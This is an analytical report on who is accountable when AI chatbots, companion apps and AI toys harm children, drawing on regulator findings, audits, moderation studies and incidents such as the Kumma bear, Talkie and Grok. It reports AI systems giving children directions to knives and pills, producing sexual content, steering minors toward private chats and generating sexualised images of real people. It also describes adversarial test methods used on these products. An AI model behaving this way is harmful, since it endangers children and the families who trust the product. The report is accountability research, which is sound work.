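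The numbers of user reports are harder to interpret. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography and 642 about self-harm, while Chai confirmed 504 and 28. Nomi confirmed two about self-harm and received none about pornography. A low count could mean that a service is safe, has few users, makes reporting difficult or has no rule against the content. Chub AI's terms, for example, did not mention pornography or specifically prohibit encouraging suicide, so it had no basis for confirming a breach.

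Some of the companies changed their services afterwards. Character.AI introduced age assurance in Australia in early 2026 and stopped offering chats to under-18s there. Nomi added a permanent instruction for its characters to reject sexual material involving children and encouragement of self-harm. Chai ended free access in Australia, which probably keeps some children out, although a paid subscription does not prove that the user is an adult.

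Chub AI blocked explicit characters in Australia and later withdrew from the country. While the block was in place, Australians who searched for some of these characters saw a message saying that local law restricted the content and that they should use a VPN, which can get around such a block by hiding a user's location.

eSafety did not test any of the companies' claims, and some of the published answers conflict. It found that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, but Chai also stated that it switched such conversations to a different model that provided "resources and de-escalation". The figures for Nomi conflict too. One passage gives the share of its models with no check for self-harm in their output as 17%, and another gives it as 83%. A tester with an account could settle the question about Chai in an afternoon. Only Nomi can settle the one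 about its models.

### The same company's models through two routes

A company that builds an app on another developer's model may not get the protections that the developer adds to its own consumer app. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, written for researchers and lawmakers in Canada, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tried to get harmful answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both the API and the consumer app to compare the two. They tested Meta AI only through its consumer app because Meta offered no public API for it at the time.

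The audit covered six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian bill, in English and French, and excluded child sexual abuse material for legal reasons. In 145 of 420 attempts (35%), the product generated the harmful content in full. The rate differed greatly between companies.

Claude Haiku, the Anthropic model in the audit, produced harmful content in 2% of attempts through the API, and Claude's consumer app also refused reliably. ChatGPT and Gemini each produced harmful content in 62% of attempts through the API. Two builders who write identical safety instructions could therefore end up with very different products if they choose different suppliers.

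In the consumer apps, the rate was 38% for ChatGPT, 67% for Gemini and 5% for Meta AI. Gemini's app appears to add almost no protection against these attempts. Its rate was five points higher than the API's, but with about 60 attempts on each, that difference could easily be chance.

Chance is a less likely explanation for ChatGPT's 24-point gap, which could come from the app's extra protections, from differences between the models, or from both. Steel and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the ChatGPT app mostly ran a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5. Researchers would need to run the same model through both routes to tell whether OpenAI protects its own users better than it protects the users of other companies' apps.

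Meta AI is better evidence that protections outside the model can work, because its classifier blocked harmful requests before the model could answer them. An app builder could put a similar filter in front of another company's model, even if that company does not supply one. However, Steel and colleagues describe Meta's approach as blunt, and a blunt filter may also block a teenager's request for help.

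The differences also appeared when testers tried to obtain self-harm material concerning children. Gemini's consumer app produced dangerous detail in two of six attempts, and ChatGPT's API produced text rationalising severe food restriction in two of six. Claude and Meta AI's app refused or blocked every attempt. These results show that such failures can happen, but six attempts are too few to estimate how often.

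The audit did not measure how often the products refuse harmless requests. Steel and colleagues argue that the market already discourages such refusals, because a user who gets too many can switch to a competitor, whereas a company may never learn that its chatbot harmed someone. This is a good reason to measure harm first, but it is less convincing for children using a toy or a school's tutoring app, who did not choose the product and can't easily replace it.

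The percentages come from tests that put the products under deliberate pressure, so they do not mean that 62% of ordinary conversations, or even of risky ones, go wrong. They also apply to the models available in mid-2026, so a builder would need to repeat the test whenever its supplier changed the model. It would also need to test the finished app, since the builder's own instructions and filters can improve or worsen the model's behaviour.

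### What tests, compelled answers and audits can establish

Staged tests are a good way to disprove a general assurance. Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps, for example, so the ban has failed if a child's account can download one. The company being tested also cannot control what the researchers find. But a single round of sign-ups, as in PIRG's test, cannot establish how consistently a company behaves.

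Regulators can compel companies to disclose facts that no test would uncover, such as the outside partner that hosted one of Chai's models. A regulator with similar powers over OpenAI could ask whether FoloToy had opened another account, which PIRG could not find out for itself. However, this method relies on evidence supplied by the company under investigation. An audit avoids that problem and gives every product the same test, so it is the best of the three methods for comparing suppliers, if the products run comparable models.

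Despite these differences, three of the investigations found companies relying on protections that others were not providing. Model developers left child safety to builders but had asked almost nothing about those builders. Companion apps relied on store ratings, and the stores relied on builders to report what their apps contained. Chai relied on a partner that checked only one side of the conversation. The Canadian audit found that builders also cannot safely assume their supplier's model will refuse harmful requests.

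These findings only partly fit Thompson's theory of many hands, which predicts that companies will neglect tasks nobody has assigned. Contracts and store rules had assigned much of this work to app builders, who still did not do it. The explanation based on information and money fits better, since the model developers had not asked who their customers were serving, and Nomi, for example, had seven employees to do all its work.

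None of these methods measures how often children encounter harmful content. eSafety has some evidence from a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17. Among those aged 13 to 17 who had used an AI assistant or companion, 4% said it had chatted with them about kissing or sex, and 3% said it had shared a sexual image or video. These figures mostly reflect experiences with general assistants, because 79% of the children surveyed had used an assistant or companion but only 8% had used a companion. The rates among companion app users could be much higher.

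## Studies of moderation on community platforms and model-sharing sites

The companion apps that eSafety asked about were all companies' products, but on community platforms and model-sharing sites, ordinary users supply the bots, characters or models. On some of these platforms and sites, volunteers also do much of the moderation. Researchers have studied for many years how volunteers moderate people, but they have much less evidence on how well the same methods work on AI.

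### Who moderates a bot on Discord

Discord consists of servers, which are chat communities that users set up and run. Discord's Community Guidelines apply to everyone, and its developer policy adds rules for people who make bots. Each server's moderators, who are usually unpaid, can set further rules.

The moderators also decide whether to admit a bot and which channels it can read. Since 2022, a bot in more than 100 servers has needed Discord's permission to read members' ordinary messages. Discord's review mainly concerns access to people's data rather than what the bot might tell a child.

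Suppose a bot built on another company's model plays a friendly innkeeper in a Discord gaming server and starts flirting with the teenagers there. A moderator can remove it from the server within seconds without asking anyone, but normally can't see its system prompt or find out whether its builder rewrote the prompt, switched models, or did nothing while the model developer released an update. The bot also stays in every other server that uses it until the builder fixes it, Discord disables it, or the model developer cuts off the builder's access. If a teenager talks to the bot in direct messages, the server's moderators can't see the conversation.

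### Reddit communities' rules on AI

Reddit divides the work similarly. The company sets site-wide rules and employs staff, known as admins, to enforce them. Volunteers run the communities, called subreddits, and write their own rules for them, including any on AI.

*AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) measured how common AI rules are on Reddit, using data on more than 300,000 subreddits collected in July 2023 and again in November 2024. The researchers used an AI model to identify the relevant rules, after checking its judgements against their own. Among the 227,737 English-language subreddits present both times, the number with an AI rule rose from 1,348 (0.6%) to 2,808 (1.2%). Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. The overall share is low partly because Reddit has many tiny communities, and more than two thirds of the subreddits had no published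 rules at all.

Of the 4,458 AI rules examined from the 2024 data, about 55% were flat bans, 24% were bans with exceptions or conditions, and 18% required members to disclose their use of AI. The most common concerns were quality and authenticity rather than members' safety.

Communities for social support were less likely than others to have an AI rule, although a bad answer there could do serious harm. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of subreddits about recovery from opioid use, warns that an AI-written reply can appear to follow a community's norms and still be inappropriate for the person asking. A moderator who looks only for broken rules would leave such a reply up. To discourage AI replies, the study suggests labelling some posts, such as those that ask for lived experience or medical expertise.

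### What moderators told interviewers

Published rules don't show how well they are enforced, but interviews with moderators offer some evidence. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) draws on interviews with 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023. Together they moderated more than 100 subreddits, the largest with over 32 million subscribers. The researchers sought out communities that restricted AI, so the interviews are better evidence of how hard a restriction is to enforce than of what moderators in general think.

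A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where experts answer questions about history, said members can post an AI answer much faster than a moderator can assess it. The moderators looked for telltale phrases, factual errors and sudden changes in a member's style. Six of them also pasted posts into detection software, but one who had tested a detector found that it flagged every poem as AI.

Most of the moderators were confident in their own methods. Lloyd and colleagues were more doubtful, because earlier research had found that people's intuitions about AI writing are often wrong and that some detectors are biased against non-native English speakers. They also mention that members of r/changemyview, a debating community, were later outraged to learn that researchers had been posting AI-written content there without disclosing it.

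Seven of the 15 moderators said AI posts had become less common after their communities adopted rules. Rules plausibly deter members who want to stay welcome, but a moderator of r/explainlikeimfive observed that bots don't read them. When automated accounts using ChatGPT attacked r/AskHistorians, its moderators had to ask Reddit's staff for help.

Reddit has since automated more of this work. Its systems block about 23 million views of spam a day and intercept about 25,000 posts and comments, according to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026). Since 31 March 2026, permitted automated accounts have carried an "App" label on their profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users that the label means "you're interacting with a machine, not a person", Social Media Today reported.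 The label covers all kinds of automation, so it doesn't show whether an account uses a generative model or who supplies that model.

Reddit is also giving moderators an optional tool, Rules Hub, that uses an AI model to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule. Moderators choose whether the tool flags suspect posts or removes them. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, reports that Reddit had tested it in over 700 communities by August 2026. The tool could save volunteers a lot of reading, but if Reddit changed the underlying model, it could start enforcing a community's rules differently even if the moderators hadn't edited them.

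Gilbert (2026), a researcher who also moderates r/AskHistorians, argues in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* that volunteers still make a large difference. She cites GPTZero's estimate that about 5% of Reddit's content is AI-generated, compared with as much as 40% of LinkedIn's, and credits moderators with part of the gap. The comparison is weak evidence of what moderators achieve, because GPTZero sells AI-detection software and people write very different things on the two sites.

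### Custom chatbots in the GPT Store

The GPTs in OpenAI's GPT Store are customised versions of ChatGPT that users make by writing instructions, uploading files and connecting outside services. OpenAI reviews each GPT before publication, and the store has no volunteer moderators. OpenAI also runs the model and holds the builder's instructions, so it has the information that a Discord moderator lacks.

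OpenAI's early reviews let through some GPTs that openly broke its rules. The company banned GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found that a search for "girlfriend" returned several of them.

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested the GPT Store more systematically. They searched it for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework" and tested 782 of the GPTs they found. For each GPT, an AI model wrote five direct requests based on the GPT's description and the relevant policy. An AI model also judged the answers, and a GPT failed if even one answer broke the policy.

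In total, 459 GPTs (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98% for romantic GPTs, about two thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones.

The researchers used search terms that turned up GPTs especially likely to fail, so these figures do not describe the whole store. The test was also stricter than some of OpenAI's rules. For example, OpenAI banned GPTs "dedicated to" romantic companionship, but the test failed any GPT that engaged in romantic role-play even once. One GPT, advertised as a tool for querying and summarising documents, failed because it wrote a university essay on request. The automated judge matched a person's verdict on 39 of 40 answers, which is encouraging, but 40 answers is a small sample for a study of this size.

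The researchers then gave the same requests to ChatGPT without any customisation. They were able to repeat the test on GPT-4 for 382 of the GPTs that had failed, and GPT-4 also failed in 348 of those cases (91%). Most builders had therefore not created the fault, although they could have written instructions to counter it. If OpenAI removed one of these GPTs, many others would still have the same problem.

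Customisation did make some romantic GPTs worse. Their builders gave them explicit romantic personas or added links to outside services offering similar chatbots, features the uncustomised models lacked. Removing the individual GPT makes more sense in those cases.

When Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI, the company replied after five days, expressed interest and directed them to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time. The researchers considered this unworkable for hundreds of GPTs. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were no longer in the store, including one that offered sexual guidance to teenagers.

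The automated testing cost $10.06, or a little over one cent per GPT. People would still need to review disputed results, which would cost more, but OpenAI can easily afford to run the test.

Checks on privacy had similar gaps. OpenAI requires GPTs that use outside services to link to a privacy policy but does not review what the policy says, according to *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025). The study found accessible policies for 92 of 109 services' domains. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), which covered 119,274 GPTs, found that only 5.8% of their connections to outside services clearly disclosed the data they collected. Some of these connections collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibits.

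### Characters on companion platforms

Companion platforms let users publish characters in much the same way. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) called Character.AI's guidelines for these users simplistic and found none on two other chatbot platforms, Coze and Cici.

In March 2025, the research firm Graphika reported more than 10,000 characters labelled as sexualised minors across five companion platforms. The characters' makers had described them openly, so the platforms could have found many of them with a keyword search.

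Problems with other characters appear only in conversation, so reading their descriptions is not enough. In September 2025, the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative published a test of 50 characters on Character.AI. Adults using accounts registered to children talked to the characters for 50 hours and recorded 669 harmful interactions. The testers chose the characters, so the result is not a rate for the whole platform.

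### Why a model is harder to judge than an image

Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face let users upload AI models. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) explains that models are difficult to moderate because they can produce countless images or texts that nobody has seen yet, whereas a moderator can look at a single image and decide whether to allow it.

A model may contain prohibited material that isn't visible in its files. GPT-J, an open language model, memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also combine scattered facts into a profile of a private person, and the site hosting it may not discover this until someone asks the model about that person.

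Moderators must also decide whether to judge a model by its maker's stated purpose, by how people have used it, or by what it can do. The stated purpose is the easiest to check, but a maker can lie about it. Actual misuse is hard to observe because people often download a model and run it elsewhere. Judging a model by its capabilities would avoid both problems, but it could rule out general-purpose image models that most people use harmlessly.

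In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded the language model GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had trained it on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and without the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. The staff eventually blocked access completely, after finding no licence or access control that would ensure people used the model only for research.

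In June 2023 Hugging Face adopted a broader policy, under which it considers where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. The site also enforces the licences developers attach to their models. That year it removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, because the licence of an underlying component prohibited political activities. Gorwa and Veale warn that such licences vary widely and contain vague terms, so a site that enforces them may remove legitimate satire.

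GitHub, a site for sharing software, has treated similar tools differently. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, which made fake nudes of women from ordinary photographs, though several copies were still online in late 2023. It was more lenient with a popular face-swapping tool that people could use for satire as well as abuse. In 2018 it apparently began requiring users to log in before downloading the tool, then dropped that requirement the following year.

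### How payment companies changed Civitai

Civitai, which specialises in models that generate images, had almost no moderation when it opened in late 2022, and its staff admitted copying their terms of service from a standard hosting agreement. In mid-2023 it banned sexual images of real people and photorealistic images of minors in sexual contexts, among other things. Software scanned every uploaded image, and people reviewed new images from any model marked as depicting a real person or a minor.

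Uploaders decided whether to mark their own models, so someone making abusive images could avoid the review by leaving the mark off. Civitai also let users offer rewards, called bounties, for models of specific real people. The site could not scan images that people made on their own computers. After the rules became stricter, one user described spending an hour downloading models of celebrities before Civitai could remove them.

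Gorwa and Veale suggested that payment companies might one day put pressure on model-sharing sites, and by spring 2025 these companies were doing so. Civitai tightened its rules on extreme sexual content in April. In May, amid pressure from payment companies and new laws on sexual deepfakes, it banned all models and images depicting real people. Its card processor still stopped serving it later that month. Civitai said the processor was unwilling to support a site that allowed even legal AI-generated sexual content.

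Civitai's ban on models of real people closed the loophole in the marking system, because moderators no longer had to decide whether such a model was meant for sexual images. It also removed models that people used for harmless fan art. Payment companies have little reason to care about that loss, since they are mainly protecting themselves from legal and commercial risk, and they don't have to give Civitai's users an explanation or an appeal.

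In July 2025, the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Payment companies probably have less influence there, because Hugging Face hosts models for free and earns money from services such as computing.

### How engineers describe their responsibility

People who build AI components often see safety as someone else's job. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Many did not think they had the power, ability or responsibility to answer the questions in ethics guidelines, such as how a system might harm people.

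Widder and Nafus attribute this partly to modular software, in which each engineer builds a part for others to combine. Engineers tended to leave harms for people earlier or later in the chain to address, and some of the remaining safety work went to low-status staff. Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common this attitude is, but they suggest that extending a company's accountability horizon would not be enough, because an engineer who learned how customers used a component might still regard the resulting harm as outside the job.

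Widder and Nafus recommend that engineers start from their own position in the supply chain and ask what they owe to the people they deal with. Reddit's moderators already work somewhat like this, doing tedious, unpaid work because they care about a particular community and its members.

### Whether volunteer moderation can work for bots

Volunteers can act only on what they see and control. The table compares the position on each kind of platform.

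| Platform | What users supply | Who can notice a fault | Who can remove the source | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | Bots | Members and moderators, in shared channels | Moderators, from one server; Discord, everywhere | The same bot in other servers |
| Reddit | Posts and automated accounts | Members and moderators | Moderators, from one subreddit; Reddit, everywhere | The same account in other subreddits |
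| GPT Store | Custom chatbots | The user; OpenAI | OpenAI | Other GPTs with the same fault |
| Companion platforms | Characters | The user; the platform, if it checks | The platform | Similar characters |
| Hugging Face and Civitai | Models | Anyone who runs the model | The site | Downloaded copies |

Local knowledge helps moderators with bots as well as people. A moderator of r/AskHistorians can tell when an answer doesn't sound like the community's usual experts, and a regular in the gaming server would notice if the innkeeper bot started flirting. With a person, the moderator could then read old posts, ask for an explanation and give a warning. But a bot's old posts are a poor guide to its behavior if it has just switched to a new model. Warning the bot is pointless, and even its builder may not know what changed.

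Bots also make volunteer moderation less efficient. If a model update causes a fault in bots on 500 servers, the volunteers on each server may have to discover the same fault and remove the bot. Hopkins and colleagues observe that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that would make failures easy to isolate and correct. A server moderator also has no contract with the model developer and may not know which company to contact.

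Uneven enforcement is often acceptable on Reddit, where it partly reflects different communities' preferences. A photography group can ban AI images while an AI art group welcomes them, and members can choose which to join. Uneven enforcement is harder to accept when the rule protects children. A 13-year-old is unlikely to choose a server for its careful moderators, and she may join one where nobody has checked the bots for months.

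Volunteer moderation also depends on other people seeing the conversation. On Reddit, any member can report a comment. A companion character usually talks to one person in private, so only that person can report it, and a teenager may not want to lose the character.

Private chatbots therefore need checks by a company that can test them, especially when the underlying model changes. OpenAI could run a test like the one by Rodriguez and colleagues on its GPTs after every model update, because it updates the model and runs the store. A companion platform could do the same with its characters if its model supplier told it about the change.

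## Incidents traced from discovery to response

If no company retests a product after its model or instructions change, the first person to notice a fault may be a child, a parent or a reporter. Six incidents between November 2025 and December 2026 show who learned of a problem, who acted on it, and which parts of the product kept working.

### Kumma and its choice of models

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), published on 13 November, reports PIRG's tests of three AI toys that their makers market for children as young as three. Two, the Miko 3 robot and Curio's plush rocket, deflected most questions about dangerous or sexual subjects. The third, FoloToy's Kumma bear, often answered such questions.

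Buyers could choose Kumma's model on FoloToy's website. With the default, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the bear explained where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags at home. In conversations of up to an hour, it also described sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself. Its instructions for lighting a match came from Mistral Large, made by the French company Mistral. News reports often didn't make clear which model produced which responses. Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*, for example, described the match instructions but named no model except GPT-4o. OpenAI can suspend a customer, but it has no control over a toy running on Mistral's model.

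PIRG's researchers raised the subject of sex themselves, and Murray and colleagues think a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. Still, FoloToy had left out protections that its competitors used. Unlike the other two toys, Kumma had no setting for the child's age. Miko 3 also retained almost nothing from one exchange to the next, so a conversation had little chance to escalate. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. FoloToy could have reduced that risk by limiting Kumma's memory, and OpenAI already knew about the weakness while it was supplying the model to a toymaker.

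The response was quick once PIRG had published:

- **13 November:** PIRG publishes its report. FoloToy at first promises to withdraw only Kumma.
- **14 November:** OpenAI confirms that it has suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy then halts sales of all its products and begins a safety audit.
- **24 November:** FoloToy announces that it is gradually resuming sales after "a full week" of review and testing.
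- **12 December:** PIRG reports that Kumma no longer explains sexual kinks or how to light matches, according to Harding (2025), in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, a story from the news agency AFP, called the halt a recall. But FoloToy's statement to PIRG promised only to stop selling toys and to audit them, not to take any back. OpenAI's suspension could affect bears that families already owned, because GPT-4o runs on servers that OpenAI controls. It could not stop FoloToy or the owner from switching to another company's model.

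OpenAI gave NPR much the same assurance about policing developers that it later gave PIRG (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*). Yet OpenAI announced the suspension only after PIRG had published its findings. There may have been little for OpenAI's software to detect, since Kumma's conversations could have passed for an adult's unless FoloToy's system prompt mentioned children. OpenAI may also have already noticed the account and still been investigating it.

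FoloToy was a small customer, so the Kumma case doesn't show whether OpenAI would be as willing to cut off a large one. Landymore raises this question about Mattel, the maker of Barbie, with which OpenAI announced a partnership in 2025.

### Which model ran Kumma afterwards

FoloToy's claims about the relaunched bear conflict. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported two GPT-5.1 models in the menu for Kumma's owners and concluded that OpenAI seemed to have lifted the suspension. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* drew a similar conclusion from FoloToy's website, which described the toys as "powered by GPT-4o". But AFP found a statement on the website that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance. MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*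 also reported the move to Coze.

OpenAI did not answer Landymore's questions in November, but in March 2026 it told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. The report that OpenAI had restored access was therefore probably wrong, at least for FoloToy's own account. The default setting most likely uses Coze, since that claim is the easiest to reconcile with OpenAI's statement. The references to GPT models could be old text or false advertising.

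Coze is a platform for building chatbots rather than a model, so its name doesn't identify the model that generates Kumma's replies. No published evidence establishes which model it is. An outsider who intercepted the bear's internet traffic might see only a connection to FoloToy's servers.

The uncertainty also makes PIRG's successful retest harder to interpret. FoloToy credited better moderation and new safety rules, while Landymore suspected that most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o. If FoloToy's own filters fixed the problem, the bear should stay safer when its model changes again, but if the new model did, an owner could bring the problem back by picking a different model from the menu.

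### Alilo and the toys on Amazon and eBay

In December 2025 PIRG also published a video of another toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, explaining what "kink" means. The bunny gave less detail than Kumma had, but it seemed to encourage the user to explore the subject. Alilo, a Shenzhen company, advertised the toy as using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Futurism found the toy, intended for children aged three and up, on Amazon for $84.99.

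This time OpenAI had no obvious customer to suspend. It told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. It was investigating whether Alilo's traffic reached its API by some other route. Alilo did not respond to Harding's request for comment.

As with FoloToy's GPT-5.1 claims, Alilo's advertising may have been false, or the company may have used a reseller or an account under another name. It may also have hired a contractor to run the toy's software. A contractor would send requests from its own servers under its own account, so the lack of traffic from Alilo's domain rules out very little. OpenAI would then need the contractor's help to find the bunny's traffic. If OpenAI suspended the contractor instead, it could disable other companies' products too.

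Amazon could remove the bunny without knowing any of this. But AI toys are difficult for a marketplace that relies on sellers' descriptions. Futurism found a bear on Amazon under several names, including WITPAW, that its seller advertised as "built with ChatGPT". The listing promised emotional support and a toy that remembers names. Amazon can't tell from the listing whether OpenAI knows about the seller.

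The problem persisted into the following Christmas season. Mortimer (2026) reported in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* on a plush bunny sold under the Luocute name and marketed for toddlers. It gave sexual replies to an adult from the campaign group Alliance 4 Children who was posing as a young child. The seller also offered voice cloning so the toy could talk in a parent's voice.

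Amazon began removing the bunny after Mortimer's newspaper, *Byline Times*, asked about it. The British government and eBay were also investigating when the story appeared on 6 November 2026. The campaigners had found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. Makers may have tested some of these toys without publishing the results, so the toys are not necessarily unsafe, but buyers had no results to check.

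Taking down a listing does nothing about the bunnies families already have. Unlike a model developer, Amazon could still warn those families, because it has the buyers' names and shipping addresses.

### Talkie leaves one store and stays in another

Talkie, operated by a Singapore subsidiary of MiniMax, is a companion app in which users create characters and chat with characters made by other users. Sorace (2026), in *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*, reported that it had 11 million monthly users.

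Warnings about the app were public before Apple acted. eSafety had noted in a guide that young people could find unsuitable content on Talkie, which included "not safe for work" filters in its character search. The Herald Sun had reported a mother's account of a character that suggested her 13-year-old daughter upload pictures of herself. It also reported that the app offered users ready-written replies that steered conversations towards flirtation. That feature came from the app's builder, so better moderation of user-made characters would not have removed it.

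Reporters from ABC News and the UK-based Bureau of Investigative Journalism collected accounts from parents in Australia and the United States who had found sexual and verbally abusive conversations between their children and characters on the AI chatbot app Talkie. In November 2026, the reporters asked Apple to comment on their investigation. Apple then removed the app worldwide, citing sexual content, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026).

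Accounts differ on when Apple removed Talkie. Faisal (2026), in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*, cites tracking data that show the app disappearing from all 51 national App Stores that carried it between 17 and 18 November. AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) gives Apple's date as "Wednesday". Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Pulls MiniMax AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, places the removal in the week of 25 November, when the investigation came out. Both 18 and 25 November were Wednesdays, so Apple may have meant the 18th, a week before the investigation was published.

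Reports also disagree about Talkie's age rating on Google Play. Prokerala says the app is rated 18+ in both stores, but Kowalski (2026), in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*, reported on 28 November that the American Google Play listing still rated it Teen. Both can be right, because regional bodies set Google Play's ratings and, according to Reuters, the rating depends on the country. The Teen rating matters to American parents because controls that allow apps for 13-year-olds would not block Talkie.

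A higher rating alone would not have solved the problem. Talkie was rated 18+ in Apple's store, but thousands of children reportedly used it.

After Apple removed Talkie, the app remained available on the web and on Google Play, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times. Copies already on iPhones also continued to work. Only MiniMax could have changed a character or filter for all of those users at once, but it had a commercial reason to be cautious about doing so. Company documents reviewed by the investigators reportedly showed that users of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on them.

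### Grok's images on X

Elon Musk's xAI both developed the Grok model and owned X, the social network where people used it. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them, and Grok's account posted the resulting images publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

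On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, but people could still make images without paying in the separate Grok app. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. *The Guardian* found afterwards that the separate app still made such images.

Three US senators asked Apple and Google on 9 January to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Neither company removed either app or made any other visible change to its store, though they may have put pressure on xAI in private.

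One company was in charge here, so Thompson's problem of many hands doesn't fit this delay. xAI could change the model, filter the requests, delete the posts and suspend the users. The images were public, so it did not need a researcher to uncover them. Yet xAI took about two weeks to announce a block, and the first version still let users generate the images another way. A better explanation for the delay is that xAI did not treat stopping the images as urgent enough.

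### Forty minutes without Telegram

Apple acted much faster against the messaging app Telegram, which it removed from the App Store one Monday evening in August 2026 after its own review found child sexual abuse material. Telegram deleted the material and banned the user who had posted it, and Apple restored the app about 40 minutes after reports of its removal began to circulate, according to MacRumors' *Telegram Briefly Removed From App Store* (2026).

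The removal protected almost nobody directly, because people who already had Telegram could keep using it and new users could still get the Mac version. The removal did make Telegram act, and Telegram could do so quickly because the problem came from one account. Talkie's problem would take longer to fix because it involved many characters and the app's own suggestions.

Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games and a longtime opponent of Apple's store rules, called Telegram's removal capricious. He argued that no large communications app could meet a standard that allows removal over one user's material. Sweeney has a business interest in weakening Apple's control, but Apple's treatment of X in January supports part of his complaint. Apple kept X in the store while Grok was posting sexualised images in public, yet it removed Telegram over material from a single user. Outsiders can't tell from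 these two cases what Apple's threshold is, if it has a consistent one.

### What happens when the app builder fails

Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It was already facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users. Its failure raises the question of who does a builder's safety work when the builder runs out of money.

A product may stop working when the company behind it goes out of business. Harding recalls that this happened with the $800 Moxie robot, and parents had to explain to their children that they could no longer talk to it. A product that has shut down can't say anything harmful, but losing it can distress a child who has become attached to it, and there may be nobody left to answer a parent's complaint.

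Character.AI is pursuing a sale instead. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that an early bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' chat histories. The deal depended on transferring those histories without asking users for permission again. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of the chats.

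In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the service will keep running and that users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

That exception will protect only the children Character.AI can identify as children. A 15-year-old who entered a false birthdate may be recorded as an adult, so her conversations could go to the buyer with the rest. A builder's weak age checks can therefore harm a child's privacy long after the conversations end.

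A sale also doesn't guarantee that safety work will continue at the same level. The buyer will need moderators and other safety staff, and knowledge of which characters and users have caused trouble. Brinsa quotes the bankruptcy court's public file on a test by a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. Character.AI's filter blocked one message in a sexual exchange, but the character then proposed moving to a private chat. A new owner that kept the filter but lost the staff who understood such gaps would probably see the same failures again.

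Some users had moved elsewhere before the bankruptcy. In June 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) quoted Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law calling smaller apps' rush to capture Character.AI's former users "a race to the bottom". The Bureau also described a platform that could not confirm whether children were taking part in its romantic or sexual role-play, because it collected no age data.

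### How the responses compare

The table sets the six cases side by side and adds the Luocute bunny.

| Case | Who brought it to light | First known action | What kept working | Known repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma | PIRG | OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a day of publication | Models from other suppliers | PIRG could no longer reproduce two of the faults |
| Alilo | PIRG | OpenAI began investigating | The toy | None known |
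| Luocute | Alliance 4 Children | Amazon began removing it after a newspaper's questions | Toys already sold | None known |
| Talkie | Parents and reporters | Apple removed it after reporters' questions | Google Play, the web version and installed copies | None known |
| Grok | Users of X | X restricted the feature after about two weeks | The separate Grok app | Partial block |
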